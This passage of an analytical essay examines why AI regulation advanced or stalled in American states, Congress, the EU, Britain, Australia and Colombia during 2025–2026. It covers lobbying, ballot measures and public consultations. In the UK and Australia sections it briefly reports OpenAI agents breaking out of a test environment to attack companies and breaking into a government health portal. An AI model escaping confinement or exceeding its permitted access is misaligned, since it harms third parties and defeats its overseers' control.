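On 9 November, before the new Congress met, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would change federal permitting rules and tell the energy regulator to protect customers from the electricity costs of data centres. Democrats did not yet have a majority, so the new party balance cannot explain the vote. The measure probably had an advantage because it concerns household bills, the subject voters care about most. In March, an analyst quoted in GZERO Media's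 *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) expected AI to be "background music" that amplified worries about the economy. On that view, AI measures do best when they are attached to an issue that is already salient.

### State laws

States have acted far more than Congress. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025) counted more than 160 state AI laws by December 2025, and AI Law Wiki's *News April 2026* (2026) lists nineteen states that had passed new ones by April 2026. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that Trump's order had not stopped them.

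Neither public opinion nor salience easily explains this gap between state and federal action, because the same people vote in both state and federal elections. They want the same rules, and care about them equally, at either level. State legislatures do not have the Senate's 60-vote rule, and with fifty of them, some will act even if each is fairly unlikely to.

Comparing states with each other is more informative:

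| State | Governor's party | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| California | Democratic | SB 53, a law on the most advanced models |
| New York | Democratic | The RAISE Act on advanced models, which the governor then proposed to rewrite |
| Illinois | Democratic | Safety and transparency standards for advanced models, with support from both parties |
| Colorado | Democratic | A broad AI law in 2024, which a lighter one replaced in May 2026 |
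| Texas | Republican | The Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026 |
| Florida | Republican | A 2025 law on AI-generated sexual images and a 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI |

Colorado is the best evidence for the organised-interest account. Its 2024 law covered automated decisions on matters such as hiring and loans, and most respondents to the Program for Public Consultation's national survey wanted strict rules for such decisions. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the law. Before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. The change is equally consistent with lobbying and with federal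 pressure, and legislators may also have decided that the original law was unworkable.

New York weakened its law too. In the week that Trump signed his order, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act's text with California's wording, a change that Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline* described as gutting the law. Her proposal is weaker evidence of industry influence than Colorado's rewrite, since a governor may reasonably want two large states to have the same rules. New York still ended up with a binding law.

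Illinois tightened its AI rules in July 2026, two months after Colorado loosened its own. Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois law the strongest AI safety framework in the country so far. The two states' laws differ in who would pay to comply. A law on the most advanced models affects a few developers, mostly in California, whereas Colorado's affected employers, lenders and insurers in Colorado, who could complain to their own legislators. This difference is a better explanation than rising national concern about AI, which cannot explain why the two states moved in opposite directions.

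Florida shows that a governor's party does not determine how a state responds to AI risk. Its Republican leaders have defied Trump by taking on AI companies, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and in September its attorney general asked a court to bar the company from developing new models without safety guardrails. Governor Ron DeSantis had been warning about AI for several years, so the policy may reflect his convictions as much as public pressure. The lawsuit also followed a shooting at Florida State University, so a triggering incident could explain it too. In late September, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate AI without blocking state laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). Attorneys general can sue under existing consumer law, which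 lets them respond to public worry without waiting for a legislature.

### How state AI bills became partisan

Few voters were paying attention when states passed their first AI rules. Jacobson and colleagues traced how legislatures in three states passed AI regulation between 2019 and 2022, following hearings, amendments and votes. They also surveyed state legislators and found partisan differences.

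| Bill | What it required | Who took part | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, tools that assess defendants before trial | Public access to documents on how the tools work | A trade body for bail insurers helped draft it | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019, AI analysis of job interviews | Notice and consent | No witnesses in the House committee | Support from both parties |
| Illinois 2021, amendment to the 2019 law | Reports on the race of applicants and hires | Some legislators objected to the burden on small businesses | A small group of Republicans opposed it |
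| Colorado 2021, insurance pricing | Self-testing and self-reporting | Insurers against civil rights and consumer groups | Party line |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | A pause on new purchases by police and schools | Six academics in favour, two industry witnesses against | Some Republicans in favour |

The study examined four possible triggers of a partisan fight: how sponsors define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who testifies, and which existing area of politics the bill joins. Idaho's bill first required proof that the tools were free of bias, and opponents disputed that there was any racial bias to correct. Its Republican sponsor then dropped that requirement and argued only for transparency, and the bill passed without opposition. The Illinois amendment moved the other way, from privacy to racial bias, and lost some Republican votes.

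Legislators and campaigners can present a new issue such as AI as a matter of policing, education, insurance or technology in general, and the parties tend to divide differently over each. Jacobson and colleagues call choosing a favourable area "subsystem shopping". Colorado's 2022 bill covered both police and schools, which helped it avoid the usual party division over crime.

The Idaho case supports a version of the organised-interest account in which firms want regulation. Bail insurers lose business if courts release more defendants before trial, and the new tools would help courts do that. The insurers' trade body therefore pushed for rules on the tools, and public opinion on AI had little to do with it.

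The two Colorado laws count against the claim that industry always wins when an issue lacks salience. Both passed despite company objections, before ChatGPT made AI a common topic. However, the 2021 insurance law had no enforcement provisions, and the 2022 law mainly restricted public bodies. A strict law on private companies would be a harder test. Democratic control of Colorado's government is also a simpler explanation for the insurance law than opinion or salience. The opposition in 2022 was unusually weak, since facial recognition developers had little lobbying experience and some police wanted a pause.

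These cases cannot show whether low attention helps or hinders regulation in general, because the researchers chose only bills that became law, leaving out those that died quietly under pressure from companies. According to Jacobson and colleagues' summary, a statistical study of the states by Parinandi and co-authors (2024) found that economic conditions such as unemployment and inflation explained which states adopted AI laws better than one-party control did. Economic trouble could work either way, since it can make people fear for their jobs or leave them no attention to spare for AI. Parinandi and co-authors also found that the party and ideology of individual legislators mattered more over time.

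Jacobson and colleagues expect agreement between the parties to become rarer as lobbying improves and vague risks become concrete. This complicates the advice to raise salience, because attention to a bill that both parties support for different reasons may either strengthen the majority's demand or alert each party to what it dislikes.

### Data centres

In American AI policy, salience should be most likely to produce action in towns where residents expect a data centre nearby. Limits on data centres won in 40 of the 41 local ballot contests held across ten states on 3 November 2026. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that about 77% of voters supported the limits, and cites a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1.

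Public opinion favored the same result, so these votes cannot show whether salience alone or opinion and salience together explain the outcome. The 77% gives net support of 0.54, matching Navigator's national figure for AI regulation. With the same balance of opinion, towns adopted limits almost everywhere, while Congress adopted no general AI law.

The form of the ballot, rather than salience, explains much of the difference. In an election for Congress, a voter who dislikes data centres has to weigh them against prices, abortion and the candidates' other positions. A ballot measure covers only data centres, so the vote of someone who gives the issue a weight of 0.02 counts as much as the vote of someone who gives it 0.5. Voters also don't need a politician to respond to them, so the result is better evidence of what people want than of how government reacts.

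Salience still mattered earlier in the process. Citizens initiated more than half of the measures, and collecting signatures takes people who care a good deal. Elected officials proposed the rest, which are better evidence of responsiveness, though only at the proposal stage. Officials who put a question to voters may also be trying to avoid blame for deciding it themselves.

The 40 victories do not show how a randomly chosen town would vote, because measures reach the ballot where opponents are organised and a project seems likely. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, counted about 266,000 votes on the measures, an average of fewer than 10,000 each. However, national polls on local data centres suggest that other places would have voted similarly.

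Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, faced the same kind of question but rejected extra reviews for certain industrial projects, including data centres (Chen, 2026, *Election results 2026*). This was the only local result that day in which attention to data centres did not lead to new limits, though a single town is weak evidence.

Some accounts of the election exaggerated what passed. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026) found at least six outright bans. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that the most common measure limits power demand, typically to 25 megawatts, and that some rules last only 180 days. One of the strictest, in Kansas, bans for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

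The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) argues that data-centre moratoriums are blunt reactions to political pressure that don't solve problems such as energy supply. This is close to Leicht's worry about salience. Caps on power demand are less blunt than the institute suggests, because they deal directly with a cost residents complain about. But they do nothing about job losses or unsafe models, and a company can build in the next county. They may even benefit owners of existing data centres by limiting new competition.

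Some winning candidates also campaigned against data centres. Slade and colleagues, writing for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, counted at least 47 who won seats in Congress after supporting a federal moratorium on data centres, 17 of them in seats their party did not hold. But the count leaves out candidates who supported a moratorium and lost, and Democrats did well nearly everywhere. A better test would compare Democrats who backed a moratorium with Democrats in similar districts who did not.

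In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott offered incentives to data centres, then paused new connections to the power grid during an energy audit. He may have been adjusting to voters before an election, as the rational anticipation route predicts, but the strain on the grid was a good reason to pause whatever voters thought. Abbott lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a statewide moratorium.

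### Money in the 2026 elections

Super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates, give the organised-interest account its most visible test. Two networks with money from the AI industry fought each other. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their results:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
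|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Backers | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million (its own figure) |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

These win rates do not show which side's money worked better. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. Its largest general election spending was more than $4 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Most other Republicans whom AI super PACs backed also lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Those losses may only reflect a bad year for Republicans.

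One primary drew far more money than any other. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for a House seat in Manhattan. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from federal records that the networks spent $21.3 million for or against him. Public First's side, which supported Bores, spent more than its opponents, about $13 million, but he lost to Micah Lasher. With 85% of the vote counted, Bores had 35% to Lasher's 39.1%.

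That result is weak evidence that the industry can punish regulators, because Lasher had the support of the governor, the retiring member and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and a Bloomberg-backed super PAC spent $10 million on the race, according to HR NEWS (2026). Bores argued afterwards that the spending against him "served to elevate the issue of AI". If he is right, lobbying can weaken its own influence by making AI more salient.

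Sledge found that the networks then put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections in November, and attributed the change to public hostility to AI and data centres. The quiet-politics account predicts this, because companies gain less from openly backing a candidate once voters are paying attention.

Leading the Future gave another reason for holding back in the general election. It considered primaries a better place to make candidates known and shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Public First's behaviour supports this explanation, because it also held back, spending $1.1 million by 26 October, even though it campaigns for the stricter rules that most voters want. But voters may distrust any money from AI companies, whatever its purpose, so public hostility could have deterred both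 networks.

Pressure also came from inside the industry. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected to the group's role in the Bores race. The investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. The employees had influence as staff rather than as voters, and their objections would have mattered even if the public had paid no attention.

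Some recipients did not adopt the donors' views. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, but Donalds endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and another leading beneficiary, called for federal guardrails. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that some members of Congress see the Democrats' victories as a mandate to act against large technology companies, and quotes Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, promising many subpoenas.

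Money may still buy access to lawmakers, and a lobby that prefers the current rules needs much less than one that wants new ones. In the next Senate, 41 votes can stop most bills, and Republicans will have 44 seats. Leading the Future could fail to persuade voters in most of the country and still keep federal AI law roughly unchanged.

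## Case evidence from the European Union, the United Kingdom, Australia and Colombia

Other democracies make law differently from the United States, so their record on AI helps show how much of the American response comes from American institutions. Several governments have also asked people directly what they want.

### Public consultations

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three public consultations from 2023 and 2024, in which governments published a plan or a list of questions and invited anyone to comment. Australia asked how to support responsible AI, and Colombia asked about a draft roadmap for adopting AI ethically. The United States asked about open model weights, the published numbers that let anyone run or alter a trained AI model.

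Aaronson and Moreno asked the same five questions about each consultation: how and when the government approached the public, what background material it provided, whether it tried to reach a broad cross-section of people, who took part, and whether it showed that it had used the comments.

Australia received 510 submissions, or roughly one for every 52,000 people. The United States received 326, roughly one for every million people, and Colombia received 73, roughly one for every 700,000.

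| Who took part | Australia (447 published submissions) | United States (326) | Colombia (73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 36% | 74% | 1% |
| Firms and trade associations | 30% | 12% | 25% |
| Universities and research groups | 15% | 8% | 58% |
| Non-profit and civil society groups | 15% | 5% | 4% |
| Government and others | 4% | 1% | 12% |

The Colombian column is not quite comparable with the others, because the form recorded each person's sector of work and so almost nobody could be counted simply as an individual. In the American column, three in four submissions came from individuals. This seems to contradict *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025), George Washington University's summary of the research, which states that most submissions came from academics, firms and policy insiders. But these individuals had chosen to write about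 a specialised question, and a third of them did so anonymously. The anonymous ones strongly favoured open models, so they were probably more like users of the #AI hashtag than like the average voter.

None of the governments advertised widely. American officials announced their consultation in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the government's official journal, then asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Colombia's science ministry released its draft two days before a consultation that lasted just over a week, and one respondent complained that the document was hard to find. Australia tried harder, allowing two months for comments and holding an online town hall for 345 people and a series of round tables. Its consultation overlapped with an official report on Robodebt, a scheme that unlawfully used automated tools to reclaim money from welfare recipients. Aaronson and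 Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made Australians more willing to take part.

There is little evidence that officials used the comments. The American agency said it had listened to concerns but did not explain how they had affected its report. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after comments closed. The ministry told the researchers that its staff had analysed the comments and worked them into the text, but the draft's structure and content stayed the same. Only Australia linked particular suggestions to decisions, such as creating a temporary expert group to help design safeguards. Aaronson and Moreno rated all three governments the same on a scale of public participation, finding that each had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public but that none had been "responsive".

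Their term is narrower than policy responsiveness. A few hundred volunteer commenters are a poor guide to what a country wants, so a government that ignored them could still be following the majority. If American officials had done what the anonymous commenters asked, they would have moved towards fewer restrictions on open models, while most Americans tell pollsters they want more regulation of AI in general. Governments also learn about opinion from polls, newspapers and elections, and the agency that collects comments usually can't pass a law.

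A good consultation does not prove that a government responds to public opinion either. Australia ran the best of the three consultations but later dropped the safeguards that resulted from it.

Consultations seem to have more influence when an organised group uses them. In late 2024 the British government proposed letting AI developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. The creative industries overwhelmingly rejected the proposal, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), and Parliament then required ministers to report on the issue. By March 2026 the government no longer preferred that option, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). Australia has also ruled out a copyright exception for AI training. These decisions went against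 what AI companies wanted, but they fit the organised-interest account because musicians, writers and publishers are also organised interests. They also match the parliamentary speeches described earlier, where copyright was the most common subject among calls for regulation.

### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and contained little about general-purpose models. After ChatGPT made such models famous, the European Parliament and the member states added duties for their developers. The Act became law in 2024.

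Officials therefore started the most ambitious AI law in any large democracy with little public attention, which counts against the idea that politicians take up AI only once voters worry about it. The later tightening fits both the salience-only account and the opinion-plus-salience account, but it is weak evidence for either, because ChatGPT changed the technology as well as the public mood. The law had been written mainly for single-purpose systems, so it had a gap whether or not voters noticed.

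In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. Parliament and the member states agreed a deal in May 2026, and the postponement became law in June. Most high-risk systems now have until December 2027 to comply, and those built into products have until August 2028 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). The same package also tightened the Act by banning AI tools that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Biometric Update's *EU pushes AI Act deadlines for high-risk systems, including biometrics* attributes the ban to a surge of such images, including some made with Grok, the chatbot on X.

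The delay is hard to explain under the opinion-plus-salience and salience-only accounts. In the simple formulas used earlier, only quiet politics can produce looser rules while most people want stricter ones, as they probably do in Europe. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* mentions reports that large American and European technology firms had lobbied for easier rules and that Washington had raised concerns. Few voters follow the compliance dates for hiring software, while images made by "nudification" apps shocked many people and needed no technical explanation. Under quiet politics, we would expect a delay in the first case and a ban in the second.

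Technical readiness could also explain this split. The Commission said it needed more time because the technical standards and guidelines for high-risk systems were not ready. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich, quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, called the delay inevitable because companies could hardly have met the original date. A ban on nudification apps needs no such standards, so legislators could adopt it at once.

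Some details don't fit a simple victory for industry. Negotiators restored a requirement that providers register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk category, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. They also gave companies three months instead of six to label artificially generated content. Lobbyists should do best on obscure provisions like these. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and have only bought time. A second postponement in 2027, after the standards were finished, would be much stronger evidence of lobbying than the first.

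### The United Kingdom

British governments have talked about the most serious AI risks since 2023 without passing a law on them. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak called loss of control an unlikely but extreme risk and said people need not lose sleep over it. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the few companies that build the most powerful models, according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). That July, the new government repeated the promise in milder words in the King's Speech, which sets out its planned laws. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) reports that 20 months later there was neither a bill nor a consultation.

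In November 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that the government could not confirm the timing of any AI bill (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). None of the 37 bills announced in the next King's Speech, in May 2026, was to regulate AI, and one would temporarily relax existing rules so that companies could test new products, including AI (Osborne Clarke, *Regulatory Outlook*, 2026).

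Public opinion does not explain the UK's missing AI bill. In one poll, 89% of British adults wanted an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. The Tony Blair Institute found that 45% saw AI as more of a risk to British society and 16% as more of an opportunity. It also notes that an anti-AI march in London drew hundreds of people in February 2026, compared with a few dozen at the same group's protest a year earlier. In a country of nearly 70 million, that turnout is better evidence that a committed minority was growing than that most voters had begun to care.

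Low salience does not explain the inaction well, because ministers spoke publicly about AI. Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer of 2026, when Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question* reported that AI was not a priority for his team. An early initiative, described in the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, was a taskforce to improve public services and growth with AI. Hughes's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that by September Burnham was telling the United Nations "I know how worried people are", and officials had threatened AI developers with legislation if they were not open about new models.

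On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. The plan that followed, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, consists of a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will lead in 2027, and a cabinet committee on AI chaired by Burnham. Asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. The government has no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days earlier, it had answered a parliamentary committee's call for comprehensive AI legislation by stressing the role of existing regulators.

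Speeches clearly changed, but legislation on AI developers did not. The government did take two other measures, neither of which obliges AI companies to make their models safer. The autumn budget put another £500 million into testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, and spending counts as policy output. The government also promised to pass a cyber security bill that would cover data centres and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

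The change in Burnham's speeches between summer and November is hard to attribute to voters, because so much else happened in that time. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked real companies. An attack that Burnham described as AI-enabled disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Burnham read MPs a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, Burnham also admitted having needed persuasion to appoint a cabinet minister for AI, and praised that minister for raising colleagues' understanding. Officials and experts seem to have influenced Burnham more than public pressure did. But Burnham also appealed to public worry at the United Nations, and a prime minister who shares voters'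 fears has little reason to separate acting on expert advice from responding to the public.

Burnham also cannot blame the obstacles that American legislators face, because a British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the bills it cares about. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, offered another explanation, that the government probably wants to stay in step with the United States to keep the special access to American models that Britain has through its AI Security Institute. President Trump told the same United Nations meeting that the United States would resist any global scheme to control AI. If Jones is right, the main restraint on British legislation is a foreign government, a factor that none of the three accounts includes.

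The existing bill comes from Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, and would prohibit developing superintelligence, meaning AI capable of seriously damaging national security. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* rated its chances poor, because bills without government support rarely become law. Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which wants a single AI regulator with real powers. The committee points out that developers cooperate with the AI Security Institute voluntarily and that regulators cannot test a model before its release. The government's threat to legislate may bring some transparency without a law, but only while companies believe the threat.

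### Australia

Australia's consultation led to a proposal that the government later abandoned and then partly revived. In its January 2024 response, the government set up the expert group on safeguards, and that September it proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. In 2025 it dropped its plans for a dedicated AI law and instead relied on existing laws and voluntary standards, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*.

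On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reversed course and promised national standards for AI, with legislation expected in early 2027. New data centres would have to put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out, and AI companies would have to pay Australian artists and writers for the use of their work. In August, the existing standards were still voluntary, according to Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia’s AI Future* (2026).

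In November the plan grew to include the most advanced models. Albanese announced a safety regulator and rules that would require developers of these models to secure them, manage serious risks, accept independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and adapt to new standards. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there was no draft bill, start date or threshold for which companies the rules would cover. Of the stages used here, Australia has reached the announcement of a proposal.

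An incident in June explains much of the November announcement. An OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for health statistics, and OpenAI told the government only in September, by writing to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Albanese published the recommendations of a review of the incident on the same day as the new safeguards. The direct harm was minor, by Albanese's account in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, but the story had a named company, a government victim and a specific failure that a reporting rule could fix.

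The government reversed its position in July, two months before it knew of the breach, so the breach cannot explain the reversal. The July promises concerned data centres, creative work and jobs, which Australians had organised around or complained about. The Straits Times describes a local backlash against data centres and the companies behind them, and Albanese said that "social licence", or public acceptance, was critical if the country was to benefit from AI. This fits the opinion-plus-salience account, which predicts that government will move first on the parts of the issue that people feel most directly. However, a government trying to protect investment from local opposition would do the same, and the July speech offered companies faster decisions on data centres in exchange for the new conditions.

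The guardrails of 2024 and the safeguards of 2026 overlap in content but seem to have different causes. Experts and submissions shaped the first set, and the government dropped it when companies and voters gave it little reason to continue. A breach that made the news prompted the second set within about two months of the government learning of it. If a consultation only supplies ideas, and ministers use them when the issue gets attention, a weak response at the time may be a poor guide to the consultation's eventual influence.

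### Comparing so few governments

The most useful comparison is between Britain and Australia. Both have parliamentary systems and Labour governments, and both promised or proposed binding AI rules in 2024 but had not passed them two years later. Both reported attacks by or with AI on government systems in 2026. In November, Albanese promised a law, while Burnham put international agreement first. The attacks may explain the difference, since Australia could name the company responsible and Britain did not yet know who had attacked its benefits department. Britain's access to American models, its coming presidency of the G20 or the two leaders themselves may equally explain it, and two countries are too few to separate these causes.

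The regression set out earlier has four unknown coefficients, so it would normally fit data from only the European Union, the United Kingdom, Australia and Colombia perfectly, even if the numbers for opinion and salience were random. Adding the United States would give five observations, but a useful test would need hundreds.

A larger study would have to account for electoral systems. In the climate panel, majoritarian governments followed opinion on separate targets more closely than proportional ones did. The European Union, most of whose members use proportional representation, has a binding AI law and majoritarian Britain does not. This does not show that proportional systems are more responsive to opinion on AI, because the Commission wrote its proposal before the public was paying much attention.

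Governments also differ in their capacity to legislate. The European Union passed a long and complicated law but was not ready to apply it on time. Britain has plenty of technical expertise, but its AI Security Institute has no legal power over developers, even though its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Colombia is the hardest case to interpret, because one ministry's rushed consultation on a roadmap shows little about what the country's congress would do if voters demanded an AI law.

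Small comparisons are better at ruling claims out, because one counterexample refutes a claim that something always or never happens. The Commission's 2021 proposal shows that governments sometimes start on AI regulation without mass attention, and the British case shows that large majorities and worried speeches are not always enough to produce a law within two years. The order of events can also exclude a cause, as it does for the OpenAI breach and Australia's July reversal. Single exceptions do not refute claims about tendencies, such as the claim that salience makes governments more likely to follow opinion.

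Better evidence should arrive in 2027. Australia expects to introduce its bill early in the year, Burnham wants G20 leaders to sign the compact in November, and the European Union's postponed rules start to apply in December. By then the incidents of 2026 will no longer be recent news. If Australia's bill reaches parliament with its penalties and regulator intact, attention to those incidents will have led to more than an announcement.
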